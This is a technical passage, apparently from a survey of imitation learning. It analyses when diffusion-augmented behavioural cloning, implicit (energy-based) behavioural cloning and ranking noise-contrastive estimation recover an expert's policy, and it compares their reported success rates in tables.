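A diffusion model learns a distribution by predicting the noise that the training procedure has added to recorded examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning*, train one on the expert's state-action pairs and then freeze it. Write ℓ(s,a) for its average prediction error on a pair, which should be low for pairs that resemble the recordings. In each recorded state the policy produces an action â, and training minimises

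E[‖a − â‖²] + λ E[max(ℓ(s,â) − ℓ(s,a), 0)].

Chen and colleagues state that both terms reach zero at the expert's policy, which is true for a deterministic expert. Both terms are zero when â = a, and the squared error is zero only then, so the expert's policy is the unique minimum for every λ, even if the diffusion model is badly wrong.

This result depends on subtracting ℓ(s,a). Without the subtraction, if ℓ has slope g at the expert's action, the minimum moves by about λg/2 in the direction that lowers ℓ. The two values of ℓ also have to use the same noise, or their difference won't vanish at the expert's action. In the experiments, though, leaving out the subtraction made little difference. In a maze task, for example, the success rate was 94.7% without it and 95.4% with it.

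The squared error is also necessary, because the second term is zero for any action that the diffusion model predicts better than it predicts the expert's action. In a test where a scripted expert moved in a spiral using four fixed actions, the diffusion model described the actions poorly. A policy trained on the second term alone succeeded in 12% of runs, compared with 85% for cloning.

### When the expert varies its actions

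The claim fails for a stochastic expert. In any state, both terms are averages over the learner's actions, so the total is linear in the learner's action probabilities. Some deterministic policy therefore always minimizes it, as in the earlier linear loss example.

When the expert driver steers to −1 or +1 equally often to avoid an obstacle, the squared error is 2 for a learner that copies this split and 1 for a learner that always steers to 0. Let D be the extra prediction error at 0. If λD is below 1, driving straight at the obstacle has a lower total loss than the expert's policy. A large enough λ moves the minimum close to the expert's two angles, which avoids the collision. But every mix of left and right then has the same loss, so the learner still doesn't recover the even split.

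Chen and colleagues also argue that the diffusion term approximately minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the expert. Their derivation gives

E_π[−log p_E(s,a)] = D_KL(π‖π_E) + entropy of π,

with both quantities on the right taken over state-action pairs. They then treat the left-hand side as an upper bound on the divergence. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, so the bound can fail. Even where it holds, minimising it also minimises the entropy. For the driver who brakes at 70% of amber lights, the left-hand side, ignoring a constant for the states, is 0.61 at the expert's policy and 0.36 for a learner that always brakes.

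Replacing the squared error with log loss doesn't fully solve this. If ℓ is the negative log probability under an ideal density model and λ = 1, the sum is minimized at a braking rate of 0.80. A perfect joint model also provides no information about the dynamics, because p_E(s,a) = d_E(s)π_E(a|s) and the policy can't affect d_E(s) in a recorded state.

The method did well in practice. The table gives average success rates over three training runs. "Implicit cloning" is the method the rest of this section discusses. A diffusion policy uses a diffusion model to generate the actions themselves.

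| Task | Cloning | Implicit cloning | Diffusion policy | Diffusion-augmented cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 92.1% | 78.3% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Picking up a block | 91.6% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 97.5% |
| Rotating a block in a robot hand | 57.5% | 13.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Four-legged robot reaching a goal | 56.2% | 23.7% | 61.8% | 70.1% |

The gain over cloning is clearly larger than the variation between runs only for the four-legged robot. Performance also depends on the weight λ. In the block-picking task, the success rate was 91.7% with λ = 0, 97.5% with λ = 0.5 and 51.5% with λ = 10. If the expert is deterministic, the exact minimum doesn't depend on λ, so the drop at λ = 10 must come from imperfect training or a policy network that can't match the expert.

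### Implicit behavioural cloning

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, train a network to give each action an energy E(s,a), and the robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy. This lets the policy jump between very different actions instead of averaging them. For each recorded pair (s,a), the training procedure draws K wrong actions ã_1, …, ã_K and minimises

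−log [ e^(−E(s,a)) / (e^(−E(s,a)) + Σ_j e^(−E(s,ã_j))) ].

This is the log loss for picking the expert's action out of K + 1 candidates. To find its minimum, let ξ(a|s) be the distribution of the wrong actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate is the expert's is proportional to π_E(a|s)/ξ(a|s). Log loss recovers true probabilities, so with unlimited data

e^(−E(s,a)) ∝ π_E(a|s)/ξ(a|s).

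Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023) prove this in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies*, assuming the network can represent the ratio. The energy therefore gives the expert's probabilities only if ξ is uniform.

The table shows what the learner recovers when the driver brakes at 70% of amber lights.

| Source of the wrong actions | Share that brake | Learned probability of braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
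| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The driver's actions at all lights | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A perfect copy of the driver | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The learner's current policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the wrong actions change as the learner changes. If the policy is proportional to e^(−E) and also supplies the wrong actions, training can settle only where π ∝ π_E/π, which means π ∝ √π_E. The learner then converges to a flatter version of the expert's policy, unless the expert is deterministic or chooses equally among the actions it uses.

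Taking a square root doesn't change which action is most likely, so a robot that picks the lowest-energy action could still act correctly. Other choices of ξ can change the most likely action, especially if the network can't represent the ratio. Singh and colleagues give an example where the expert's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the wrong actions follow one with mean 0, and the learner can fit only the mean. As the number of wrong actions per example grows, the fitted mean tends to 2.

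A deterministic choice also can't reproduce a stochastic expert, no matter how accurate the energy is. To recover the expert's policy, the robot would have to sample actions with probability proportional to e^(−E).

### The sampler that Florence and colleagues used

Florence and colleagues drew wrong actions uniformly in one version of their method. In a simulated particle task with 2,000 demonstrations, that version failed with more than five action dimensions, because uniform samples rarely fall close enough to the expert's action to be informative. Another version starts from uniform samples and moves them towards low energy with Langevin steps. It worked reliably up to 16 dimensions, but its loss doesn't correct for the resulting change in ξ.

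*Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (Ta, Cousineau and colleagues, 2022) identified this missing correction and a second error in the sampler. With step size η, the noise should have standard deviation √η, but the published formula used η, so the sampler adds too little noise, as EDM's does. The wrong actions come from neither a uniform distribution nor the learner's policy, so neither result above gives the exact limit.

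In their own tests, the incorrect formula worked better than the correct one. Ta and colleagues suggest that training on the loss actually maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between states and actions, and that wrong actions very close to the expert's help with this maximisation. The bound requires the wrong actions to be drawn independently from the expert's overall action distribution, as in the second row of the table. A sampler built this way did about as well as the original in a two-dimensional task, but it would not recover the expert's probabilities.

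They also tried a joint energy model of observations and actions, which resembles EDM. It fitted the training data within a few passes but did very poorly on new observations. They attribute the poor performance to the training procedure, which treats every observation outside the recordings as a wrong example.

### Ranking noise-contrastive estimation

If one can compute ξ, the correction is to divide each term e^(−E(s,a)) in the loss by ξ(a|s), as ranking noise-contrastive estimation does. Then ξ cancels at the minimum, leaving e^(−E(s,a)) ∝ π_E(a|s).

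Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator is consistent when the energy class contains the expert's policy and standard continuity and boundedness conditions hold. The sampler can have its own parameters and learn from the same recordings during training. The estimator is consistent even if those parameters don't converge, because the population loss has the same minimum for every sampler in the class. In EDM, by contrast, errors in the fitted distribution move the minimum.

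A bad sampler can still slow learning. If the wrong actions are too easy to tell apart from the expert's, the gradient almost vanishes before the energy is accurate. With K wrong actions per example that match the expert's distribution, the variance of the parameter estimates is 1 + 1/K times that of maximum likelihood, or 10% higher when K is 10.

An experiment on planning paths around obstacles shows how much the correction can matter. Both energy methods used the same kind of learned sampler, but only one corrected for it. At each decision, the policy either drew one path segment or drew 48 and kept the one it rated most likely.

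| Method | Collision rate, best of 48 | Collision rate, one draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit cloning, no correction | 10.7% | 20.3% |
| Ranking estimation | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Diffusion policy | 5.6% | 9.9% |

The correction reduced collisions in both columns. Ranking estimation did slightly worse than the diffusion policy with a single draw, which is closer to a test of the whole learned distribution. Its lead therefore comes from choosing well among candidates. In a harder task, the policy had to push a T-shaped block to a target using camera images. Basic ranking estimation covered 82.4% of the target, compared with 86.4% for the diffusion policy. A version of ranking estimation that also trained the energy on partly noised actions covered 88.4%.

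### The methods compared

The next table compares these methods with ValueDICE and EDM. All of them also require a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and the implicit methods must sample from e^(−E) if the expert is stochastic.

| Method | Fitted distribution | Link to the dynamics | Parameters shared with the policy? | Further condition for consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
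| ValueDICE | None, but it fits a function ν | Flow equations on recorded transitions | No | ν is unrestricted and training solves the game |
| EDM | Visited states | None | Yes | The logits can fit any state distribution without changing the policy |
| Markov balance imitation | Transitions, and next state-action pairs | Fitted transitions, which cancel when exact | No | Both fitted densities converge to the truth |
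| Diffusion-augmented cloning | State-action pairs | None | No | The expert is deterministic |
| Implicit cloning, uniform wrong actions | None | None | No | The uniform range covers the expert's actions |
| Implicit cloning, wrong actions from the policy | The policy itself | None | Yes | The expert chooses equally among the actions it uses |
| Ranking estimation | Wrong actions | None | No | The sampler covers the expert's actions and its density is computable |
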